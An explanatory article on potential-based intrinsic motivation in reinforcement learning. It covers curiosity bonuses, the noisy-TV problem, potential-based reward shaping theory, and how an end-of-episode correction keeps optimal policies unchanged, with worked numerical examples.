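# Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM): curiosity rewards that leave optimal policies unchanged

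## Curiosity rewards and how they can change the best policy

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many agents receive a bonus for novelty or surprise on top of the task reward, to encourage exploration. But an agent may learn to pursue the bonus and do the task badly, or not at all. PBIM adds the bonus during an episode and subtracts it on the last step, with a suitable adjustment for discounting, so the best behaviour for the task alone remains the best. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), at North Carolina State University, presented the method in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. Later that year, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) extended it to a family of related methods in *Potential-Based Intrinsic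 Motivation*.

### Policies, returns and critics

The standard mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The tasks here run in episodes of N steps, numbered 0 to N−1. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, dies or runs out of time, so N can differ between episodes.

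The reward that the task itself gives is the extrinsic reward, R(t) at step t. The return from step t is the discounted sum of everything from there to the end:

U(t) = R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + … + γ^(N−1−t) R(N−1)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now adds only about 0.37 to the current return. In a task where the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, this discounting is almost the only reason for the agent to reach the goal quickly.

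The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action whose Q is highest when the agent acts optimally from then on. Several actions can tie for the highest Q, so a task can have more than one optimal policy. An extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if the same actions still have the highest Q in every state. The agent has to estimate these values. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the training algorithm in most of the experiments described here, a learned function called the critic estimates the return from a state or history. Training then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated.

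All of this assumes that the agent receives some reward. When rewards are sparse, meaning that almost every step gives no reward, an agent that starts with random actions may never see one. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of rooms, keys and traps, a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents trained on the task reward alone in a simulated nine-room maze with a single reward of 1 in the farthest room, and no run reached the goal.

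The usual remedy is reward shaping. The designer adds a shaping reward F to the extrinsic reward R and trains the agent on R + F. F is meant as a hint, but the agent maximizes the sum and so treats F as part of the goal. An old example is the simulated bicycle of Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). As Forbes and colleagues retell it, the designers rewarded the rider for moving towards a goal, and the rider could collect unlimited reward by circling without ever arriving. Every loop includes a stretch towards the goal, so if moving away carries no penalty, each further loop adds reward.

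### Three ways to pay for novelty

An intrinsic reward is a shaping reward that the agent's own machinery computes, with little or no knowledge of the task. The simplest version counts visits. In their DoorKey experiments, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door on a small grid, Forbes and colleagues used

F(t) = α / n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s in the current episode, the present visit included, and α sets the size of the bonus. The first visit pays α, the second α/2, the third α/3. Other researchers have used 1/√n, which declines more slowly. Because this particular count starts afresh in each episode, the bonus never dries up over the course of training. It also breaks the Markov assumption, since the reward for entering a square depends on how often the agent has already stood there.

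Counting fails where hardly any state ever recurs exactly, as with camera images. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, proposed to pay for failed predictions instead. Predicting raw pixels would be a poor basis for this, they argue: leaves moving in a breeze stay unpredictable forever and have no bearing on anything the agent does. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) therefore trains three components together. An encoder φ turns each state into a list of numbers, its features. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model takes the features of the first state together with the action and predicts the features of the second, φ̂(s(t+1)). The intrinsic reward is the size of the forward model's error, with a scaling factor η:

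F(t) = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t+1))‖²

The inverse model trains the encoder to represent whatever helps predict the agent's last action. Leaves moving in the wind do not help, so training does not push the encoder to represent them, and errors in predicting them should not add to the reward.

Random Network Distillation (RND), from Burda and colleagues, dispenses with predicting the future. It uses a target network f, which keeps its random initial weights forever, and a predictor network f̂, which learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations x that the agent meets:

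F(t) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs like those in their training data, so a large error in predicting the target's output marks an unfamiliar observation, even though the output means nothing in itself. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on unseen images of that other digit fell as the digit's share of the training data rose.

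Bonuses of this kind help. In the nine-room maze where the task reward alone never led agents to the goal, Burda and colleagues added a prediction-error bonus, and agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. ICM and RND are still standard baselines, and *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes them among its representative curiosity methods.

### The noisy television and the dancing skulls

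A prediction can fail for reasons other than novelty. The RND paper lists four sources of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the prediction target, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict the target, and a training process that fails to find a good predictor. Only the first indicates that the agent is somewhere new. Randomness causes the most trouble because more experience doesn't remove it. If the next state is random, even a perfect forward model makes errors, and under a squared-error reward the expected reward levels off at the variance of the features (times η/2 in ICM) instead of falling to zero.

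The standard thought experiment for this is the "noisy TV", a screen of random images that an agent rewarded for prediction error would watch indefinitely. Burda and colleagues put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two versions of the forward-error bonus, one with ICM-style features and one with the features of a fixed random network. The television drastically slowed learning in both, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The ICM-style features failed because a sudden change of picture reveals which action the agent took. Training the inverse model therefore makes the features encode the picture, including its random content, even though Pathak and colleagues had expected their features to ignore irrelevant noise.

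This can happen without a television. In Burda and colleagues' RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. A comparison agent whose bonus was forward prediction error ended up oscillating between two rooms, because near the boundary no model could predict whether its next step would take it across. Its final mean score was 400, much lower than the 2,497 that PPO scored with no bonus. RND scored 8,152.

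RND partly avoids this trap because its target is a deterministic function of the observation, which the predictor could in principle learn exactly. But a screen that keeps showing new pictures will keep producing prediction errors. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that in a maze test, a noisy TV cut the success rate of PPO with RND by about 11%, against about 8% for SGCRL, a method that trains the agent to reach a specified goal. That gap is small, but the RND agents stayed in the TV's room roughly two to four times as long as the SGCRL agents.

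Burda and colleagues also describe an odd behavior of RND agents under the heading "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could obtain reliably, it often kept returning to dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, which would keep the prediction error high. They observed this behavior by watching the agents play and did not measure how it affected the score.

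One old way to handle noise is to reward learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls, instead of the error itself. A television that never becomes more predictable then gives no reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. Pathak and colleagues did not use it in 2017 because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure progress. More recent work has returned to the idea. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists a reward derived from the system's improvement among the defining features of computational curiosity, and *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) points to several recent noise-robust methods built on learning progress.

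*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) also gives a theoretical example, a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At startup the agent chooses between an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a display of random digits and colours that follows a rule the agent already knows. The paper works out the exact optimal policies, so poor training can't explain the results. Under a count-based reward summed over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection. The same is true under two standard surprise rewards for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The information-gain objectives tested in the paper can also favour policies that acquire less evidence than another available policy would. A curiosity reward can therefore fail as a guide to exploration, apart from any effect it has on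 the task.

### When standing still pays

Randomness is not necessary for the trouble. Consider an agent in DoorKey, which pays 1 at the goal, with the count reward α/n and no noise anywhere. It has visited its present square n times, counting the current step. It can take the efficient action now, or first waste t steps, for instance by turning left and right on the spot. Forbes and colleagues show that wasting them is strictly better if

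1 − γ^t < Σ αγ^k / (n+k+1), summed over k = 0, 1, …, t−1

The left side is the loss from receiving the goal reward t steps late, and the right side is the intrinsic reward for t more visits to the same square. With γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 and n = 1, one wasted step loses 0.005 of goal reward and adds 0.025/2 = 0.0125 of intrinsic reward, so the agent should stall. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the same step loses 0.01 and adds 0.0025, so the agent should move on.

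How long should it stall? Since 1 − γ^t equals (1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1)), both sides split into matching terms, one for each wasted step, and another step pays exactly as long as α/(n+k+1) is greater than 1−γ. If the first wasted step does not pay, no longer wait will either. For the three settings that Forbes and colleagues tested, this gives:

| γ | α | Cost of one wasted step | Reward for it at n = 1 | Wasted steps that pay |
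|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.995 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 3 |

In the last two rows, one further step would exactly break even. The agent has the same incentive to waste steps on other squares. Even an agent that learned perfectly would still waste them, because the count resets in every episode and so the incentive does not fade with training.

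The inequality assumes that the delayed goal reward is worth its full 1, as it is when the agent is about to step onto the goal. In general, if W is the discounted reward still to come when the agent proceeds at once, and stalling only delays those later rewards, a wasted step loses (1−γ)W. When the goal is far away and the states along the route have already been visited often, W is small, so the agent loses little by stalling. The setting in the first row may therefore not be safe everywhere, even though it looks safe beside the goal.

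### Why a smaller coefficient is not enough

Shrinking α can stop the bad behaviour in a small grid, and the table shows a setting where it does, at least near the goal. But the safe size depends on how far away the task reward is, which the designer of a sparse-reward task tends not to know. In the nine-room maze where Pathak and colleagues tested ICM, the best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.03 at the start. A source of noise that gives a bonus of c on every step is worth nearly c/(1−γ), or 100c, to an agent that stays with it for a long episode. Ignoring any bonus along the route, staying with the noise is worth more than going to the goal once c exceeds 0.0003. If the distance doubles, that limit falls to about 3% of its previous value.

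Shrinking the bonus makes it less distracting but also less helpful, because the coefficient scales both effects together. A bonus too small to justify any detour gives the agent little reason to explore when the task penalizes each step or a fall. Forbes and colleagues write that tuning the coefficient may reduce the usefulness of intrinsic motivation and carries no general guarantee of preserving the optimal policies. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that most methods still combine the two rewards with a fixed, hand-tuned coefficient, and that most do nothing to keep the bonus consistent with long-term extrinsic return.

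A designer can instead lower the coefficient step by step to zero, as Behboudian and colleagues did in a method called PIES (2022). This restores the original task and its optimal policies, but the agent must do part of its training without the bonus. PBIM keeps the bonus throughout training and converts it to a potential difference whose total over an episode the agent cannot influence.

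## Potential differences and the condition that keeps optimal policies unchanged

The designers of the simulated bicycle charged nothing for moving away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed a shaping reward that charges for the way back automatically. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and each move from s to s' pays the discounted change in potential:

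F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping. Φ can be any bounded function of the state, even a misleading one, as long as γ is the agent's own discount factor.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Write out the discounted sum of the shaping rewards over the first n steps:

[γΦ(s(1)) − Φ(s(0))] + γ[γΦ(s(2)) − Φ(s(1))] + … + γ^(n−1)[γΦ(s(n)) − Φ(s(n−1))]

The term γΦ(s(1)) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every other term in the middle. The sum telescopes to

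γ^n Φ(s(n)) − Φ(s(0))

If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, because γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded. Only −Φ(s(0)) remains, and it depends on nothing except where the agent started. The same sum starting from any state s and action a gives

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q' is the action-value with shaping and Q the action-value without it. Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

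In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the proof in another form. The optimal action-values satisfy the Bellman equation, so Q(s, a) is the expected value of R + γ max_a' Q(s', a'). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ as its solution. Klassen adds that shaping shifts the values of every policy by −Φ(s), whether or not the policy is optimal. A policy that falls slightly short of the optimum under the shaped reward therefore falls short by the same amount in the original task.

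### A task with three states

Suppose a task has a start A, a middle state B and a goal G, where nothing further happens. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can move to G for a reward of 1, or back to A for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, going straight to G from B is worth 1, and going back to A once before going to G is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each forward move. Going from B to the goal is now worth 1.3. But an agent that forever shuttles between B and A collects 0.3 on every second step. From B, this is worth 0.27/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.42, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

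If potential differences replace the bonus, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0, the move from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and each move out of B gives −0.5. A round trip from A adds 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 to the discounted return.

| Choice in B | Task reward alone | With the forward bonus | With the potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to G | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Go back to A | 0.81 | 1.42 | 0.31 |

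The bonus reverses the order of the two choices. The potential difference penalizes the agent for stepping onto the goal, but it lowers the value of both choices by Φ(B) = 0.5, so the gap between them stays at 0.19.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse: without further assumptions about the task, adding any reward that isn't a potential difference may lead to suboptimal policies. This result concerns rewards that depend on a single transition. It matters to a designer who doesn't know the transition function, since only potential differences are safe for all possible dynamics. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that readers sometimes misread the converse as saying that every useful shaping reward must be a potential difference. In a known task, other bonuses can be harmless. In the three-state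 task, for instance, any forward bonus below about 0.267 leaves the goal as the better choice in B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task.

### A fixed potential as a first guess

The theorem guarantees that adding a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but whether it helps the agent learn depends on the potential. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value of each state as its potential. In the example, that means Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0. Moving from B to the goal then gives a total reward of 1 − 1 = 0, and moving back to A gives 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, so an agent that looks only one step ahead already chooses correctly. These values aren't known before training, so for a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80%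 of the time, they used a rough estimate of minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Why does a good potential speed up learning? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found an exact answer for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step it moves the entry Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s', a'), where r is the reward it has just received. Compare a learner that receives the shaping reward with a second learner that does not, but whose entries for each state s all start higher by Φ(s). The first learner changes its entry in proportion to

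r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The second learner makes the same change, because its entries for s' and s already include Φ(s') and Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). The learners also behave identically if they choose actions based only on the differences between entries. Most common rules do this, including always taking the best action, or usually taking it and occasionally choosing at random.

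For a tabular Q-learning agent, a fixed potential is equivalent to an initial guess at the values. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, the time before the agent first finds the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low. In deterministic tasks, optimistic initial values keep that growth polynomial.

The equivalence was proved for values stored in a table. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the values. For example, in 2025 experiments that Bahrpeyma describes, Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved the effect of shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory this shifts the values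 by a constant and should make no difference.

### What goes wrong when the episode ends

Ng and colleagues' proof covers tasks that never end and tasks with an absorbing state, which the agent enters and can never leave. Most training runs stop the episode instead. Let s(N) be the state that the agent reaches with its last action, at step N−1. The telescoped sum is then

γ^N Φ(s(N)) − Φ(s(0))

and the first term no longer vanishes. The agent's choices influence both where the episode ends and how long it lasts, so they influence this term too.

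*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. Entering g1 brings a task reward of 0 and entering g2 brings 100, so the agent should prefer g2. The potential is 1000 at g1, 10 at g2, and 0 at the state before them. With shaping, the reward is 1000γ for entering g1 and 100 + 10γ for entering g2. The agent therefore prefers g1 whenever γ is greater than 10/99 (about 0.1), which includes every discount factor in ordinary use.

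This preference would bring no advantage in a task that continued forever. An agent that stayed in g1 would receive a small negative reward, γΦ(g1) − Φ(g1), at every further step, and the discounted total from its arrival would be exactly −Φ(g1). Ending the episode removes these negative rewards. Even a single terminal state can change the optimal policy if γ is less than 1. If G in the three-state task has a potential of −2 and the episode ends there, moving from B to the goal brings 1 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −1.3, whereas shuttling forever brings −0.5, so the optimal policy is to avoid the goal.

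Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final transition. That also fails, because the sum then stops one step sooner and leaves γ^(N−1)Φ(s(N−1)), the potential of the state before the last, which also depends on the agent's choices. The 2017 paper fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The last shaping reward becomes −Φ(s(N−1)), which, after discounting, cancels that leftover term. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. Any state can then be the last one, and its potential is zero in an episode that ends there but can keep its usual value in episodes that continue past it.

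### Potentials that depend on the action or the time

A designer may want to recommend actions rather than states. Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan introduced potentials for this purpose in 2003, with the shaping reward

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

where a' is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. In the three-state task, suppose the designer recommends moving from B to the goal with a potential of 0.5 and gives every other action a potential of 0. With shaping, the recommended action has a value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and going back has 0.81. An agent that simply takes the action with the higher value would do the opposite of what the designer advised. The remedy, which the 2019 slides *Different Approaches for Reward Shaping* write out, is to add Φ(s, a) back to the learned values before comparing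 them. That is easy with a table of action-values. PPO, whose critic values states rather than actions, has no such table.

Curiosity rewards also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change too, if the shaping reward is

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

with t the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' the time at which it arrived in s'. Each potential has to keep the value it had on arrival. The number that one step adds is then the same number that the next step subtracts, and the sum telescopes as before. Action-values shift by −Φ(s, t), which doesn't depend on the action. In episodes that end, the final potential must still be zero or otherwise beyond the agent's influence.

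Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge, though some earlier researchers had thought that an agent could not settle on a policy before the potential did. They demonstrated the result with random potentials that kept changing throughout training. They also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential changes, because initial table values cannot reflect later changes. A changing potential can therefore keep steering exploration during training, which fixed initial values cannot do.

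### An attempt to convert any reward

All of these methods require the designer to invent a potential. Someone who already has a reward in mind, such as "pay 1 for every move to the right", needs a way to convert it. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed one in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Call the desired reward R†. Alongside the main task, the agent learns a second set of action-values, Φ(s, a), for the reward −R†. Once these values are accurate for the agent's policy, they satisfy

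Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')]

where E stands for the expected value over the next state and action. Rearranging this gives E[γΦ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The potential difference therefore pays the desired reward on average.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the conversion in 50 runs of 100 episodes each on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner, rewarding every move right or down. Agents that received this reward without the conversion got worse with training as they discovered loops that gave them reward. Agents with the converted reward learned faster than agents with no shaping.

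Because the potential depends on the action, a term has to be added back. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potential Φ₀(s, a) remains after telescoping, so setting it to zero leaves nothing to add. Behboudian and colleagues (2022), who proposed PIES as a replacement, showed that this is wrong. According to Forbes and colleagues' summary, the conversion preserves optimality for the first action of a trajectory, but later actions may be suboptimal for the task.

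This is because a sum that starts at a later step t leaves the potential at that time, −Φ_t(s, a), and by then the agent has learned nonzero values. After the second set of values has converged, −Φ_t(s, a) equals the expected discounted total of R† from that point on. The shaped action-value is then the task's action-value plus all the R† still to come, as if the designer had added R† without converting it. The potential form alone therefore doesn't guarantee that optimal policies stay unchanged if the remaining term depends on the action.

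### Why novelty rewards do not fit

The theorem of Ng and colleagues requires a shaping reward that depends only on a single transition, but an intrinsic reward usually depends on more. If an agent stays on the same square in DoorKey, a potential defined on squares gives it the same shaping reward, (γ−1)Φ(s), at every step. The count reward, however, shrinks with each visit, and the RND reward depends on everything the predictor has trained on, including data from earlier episodes.

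One way around this is to add the visit counts to the state, which makes the count reward an ordinary function of a transition. For RND, the state would have to include the predictor network's weights. Bahrpeyma cautions that a proof about the combined process of learner and environment does not imply that the original task's optimal policies are unchanged.

Enlarging the state also leaves the term at the end of the episode in place. If the potential may depend on the whole history, any sequence of rewards F(0), F(1), … can be written as a sequence of potential differences by starting from Φ(0) = 0 and setting Φ(t+1) = (Φ(t) + F(t))/γ. But γ^NΦ(N) is then the discounted total of the intrinsic reward the agent collected, and the agent should have no incentive to increase that total. Setting Φ(N) to zero removes the incentive but changes the last reward.

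Apart from its flaw, Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion is difficult to use with curiosity rewards because it needs accurate values for R†. Forbes and colleagues point out that values for most intrinsic rewards cannot be expected to converge, because the rewards keep changing.

### The condition for arbitrary potentials

Forbes and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the potential be a function of the state. They attach a number Φ(t) to each time step, and it may depend on states, actions, visit counts, earlier episodes or the weights of a network. The shaping reward is F(t) = γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t) for steps 0 to N−1. Starting at any step t, the telescoping sum gives the return with shaping:

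U'(t) = U(t) + γ^(N−t)Φ(N) − Φ(t)

This is Grześ's formula, extended to every step of the episode and to potentials that depend on more than the state. Taking the expected value for a given history and a given action a(t) turns the returns into action-values:

Q'(t) = Q(t) + E[γ^(N−t)Φ(N) − Φ(t)]

Theorem 1 of the PBIM paper follows. If, at every step t from 0 to N−1, the expectation on the right does not depend on a(t), the shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. All the actions available at step t gain or lose the same amount, so the same ones remain best. (The printed definition of the action-value omits the factor γ before the value of the next step, but the argument doesn't depend on that slip.)

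The quantity in the brackets is the discounted shaping reward still to come, so the condition requires that no action change its expected value. This must hold at every step and after every history, or the agent could gain through a later choice. We can show that no policy then changes the expected total by working backwards from the latest step at which an episode can end. On that step, no action changes the expected shaping reward. On the step before, the plan for the last step therefore does not affect the expected shaping reward still to come, and by the condition the current action does not either. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to step 0.

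The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier three-state task, with the forward bonus now 0.1, going straight from B to the goal earns 0.1 in bonuses. Going back to A first earns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.171. The bonus still to come depends on the action, so the condition fails. Yet going straight to the goal is worth 1.1 in total and going back first is worth 0.981, so the optimal policy does not change. When a shaping reward violates the condition, the theorem does not apply, and whether the optimal policy changes depends on the task.

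Forbes and colleagues show how the earlier methods satisfy the condition. Potentials of the state, or of state and time, are already fixed when the agent chooses its action, so −Φ(t) cannot depend on that choice. Grześ sets the final potential to zero, which removes the final term, so neither term depends on the action. Theorem 1 also allows both terms to depend on the action, provided the two effects cancel in expectation. PBIM uses a potential of this type, with a final value that cancels the intrinsic reward the agent has collected.

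## How PBIM converts an intrinsic reward

In ordinary reward shaping, the designer chooses a potential and derives the reward from it. Forbes and colleagues work in the other direction: they start from an intrinsic reward F and look for a potential that produces it. Let U_F(t) be the intrinsic return, the discounted sum of the intrinsic rewards from step t to the end of the episode:

U_F(t) = F(t) + γF(t+1) + … + γ^(N−1−t) F(N−1)

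Everything after the first term equals γ times the intrinsic return from the next step, so

F(t) = U_F(t) − γU_F(t+1)

With Φ(t) = −U_F(t), the right side is γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t). Any sequence of rewards can therefore also be written as potential differences using a potential made of future rewards instead of past ones.

The training program never has to compute this potential, which depends on future intrinsic rewards that are unknown at step t. It only has to give the agent the difference in potential as a reward, and that difference is F(t), which is known at that step.

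The agent still receives F exactly as before, and F can still change the optimal policies. The problem is that no rewards remain after the last step of the episode, so U_F(N) and Φ(N) are both zero. The condition in Theorem 1 then involves only −Φ(t), and it requires that no action change the expected value of U_F(t), the intrinsic reward still to come. In most tasks of interest, actions do change it. The conversion by Harutyunyan and colleagues failed for the same reason.

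### The last reward cancels the others

Forbes and colleagues keep Φ(t) = −U_F(t) for every step before the end and change only Φ(N). Over a whole episode, the discounted total of the shaping rewards is γ^NΦ(N) − Φ(0), which equals γ^NΦ(N) + U_F(0). The total is zero if

Φ(N) = −U_F(0) / γ^N

The new value affects only the reward for step N−1. Since U_F(N−1) = F(N−1), that reward becomes

F'(N−1) = γΦ(N) − Φ(N−1) = −U_F(0)/γ^(N−1) + F(N−1)

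The last term in U_F(0) is γ^(N−1)F(N−1). Divided by γ^(N−1), it cancels the F(N−1) on the right. This leaves the PBIM rule:

F'(t) = F(t), for t = 0, …, N−2

F'(N−1) = −Σ γ^(n+1−N) F(n), summed over n = 0, …, N−2

The exponents are negative, so the correction divides each earlier reward by γ once for every step since the agent received it. If the agent receives a reward of 1 and the correction subtracts 1/γ^k after k steps, the agent gains nothing overall, because the subtracted amount is exactly 1 when discounted back k steps.

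Take an episode of four steps with γ = 0.9 and intrinsic rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. The program pays the first three as usual. On the last step it pays

−(1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9² + 0.25/0.9) = −(1.372 + 0.617 + 0.278) = −2.267

Discounted to the start of the episode, the first three rewards add up to 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 = 1.6525, and the correction is −0.729 × 2.267, or −1.6525, so the total is zero. The agent never receives the 0.2 for the last step, so it gets no novelty bonus for the state in which an episode ends, however unfamiliar that state is.

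The rule also removes the incentive to stall in DoorKey. Without PBIM, with γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, an agent one step from the goal gains 0.0125 of count reward by wasting a step and loses 0.005 of goal reward. With PBIM, it still receives the 0.0125, but the correction subtracts an extra 0.0125/0.995 one step later, which is exactly 0.0125 when discounted to the time of the choice. Only the loss of 0.005 remains, so the agent does better by stepping to the goal.

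The exponent differs between publications. Forbes and Roberts (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)*, apply the correction at step N, after the agent has received all N intrinsic rewards, so the exponent n−N is right. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, apply it at step N−1 but print the exponent i−N, where i counts the steps. It should be i+1−N. The printed exponent makes the correction too large by a factor of 1/γ. In the example, the reward at the last step would be −2.519 and the discounted total −0.184, so the agent would lose return by collecting novelty. The printed exponent looks like a misprint, because two other formulas in the same paper have the right one.

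### A running total is enough

Taken literally, the rule requires the program to store every intrinsic reward until the episode ends. In fact a single number is enough. Define a running total by

A(0) = 0, A(t+1) = (A(t) + F(t)) / γ

Each step adds the newest reward and divides the whole total by γ. By step N−1, each earlier reward F(n) has therefore gone through N−1−n divisions, exactly as the rule requires. The algorithm is:

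1. At the start of an episode, set A to 0.
2. After each step, compute the intrinsic reward F. If the episode continues, pay R + F and replace A by (A + F)/γ.
3. If the step ended the episode, pay R − A.

The program doesn't need to know in advance when the episode will end. If it runs several copies of the environment in parallel, each copy needs its own A.

The running total can also serve as the potential. It is the potential made of past rewards, whose differences equal F(t). If Φ(t) = A(t) before the end and Φ(N) = 0, the last difference becomes −A(N−1), which is the correction. In the example, the two potentials have these values:

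| Time t | F(t) | PBIM pays | Potential of Forbes and colleagues | Running total as potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.798 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.887 | 1.111 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.430 | 1.790 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −2.267 | −0.200 | 2.267 |
| 4 (end) | – | – | −2.741 | 0 |

The potentials in the last two columns produce the same rewards. At every time t they differ by U_F(0)/γ^t, here 1.798/0.9^t, and a potential of the form K/γ^t gives a shaping reward of γK/γ^(t+1) − K/γ^t = 0. The general potential in the extended paper by Forbes and colleagues contains a free constant, and two choices of that constant give these two columns.

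The first potential is the negative of the intrinsic reward still to come. The second is the total intrinsic reward already received, with each reward divided by the discount factor once for every step since the agent received it. This total is known at the time of each choice, so if PBIM uses it as the potential, it doesn't need two action-dependent terms to cancel. PBIM then applies Grześ's rule, that the final potential is zero, to a potential that depends on the history of the episode.

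### Why actions cannot change the total

From any step t, the remaining discounted PBIM rewards telescope to γ^(N−t) × 0 − A(t) = −A(t). This holds in every episode, not only on average. In the example, the total from step 2 onwards is 0.25 − 0.9 × 2.267 = −1.790, which is −A(2). If the episode had ended at step 2, the agent would have received −1.790 at that step. If the agent had found something very novel at step 2 and received 5 instead of 0.25, the correction on the next step would have been −7.545, and the total would still have been 5 − 0.9 × 7.545 = −1.790.

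The action at step t can therefore matter only if it changes A(t), which consists of the rewards F(0) to F(t−1). Forbes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the intrinsic reward at a step does not depend on later actions. In the extended paper, they call such a reward future-agnostic. It may depend on the current action, on everything earlier in the episode and on previous episodes. Forbes and colleagues say that count rewards, ICM and RND qualify. Under this assumption, A(t) is already fixed when the agent chooses its action at step t, so every available action shifts in value by the same −A(t). Theorem 1 then applies, and the optimal policies stay the same.

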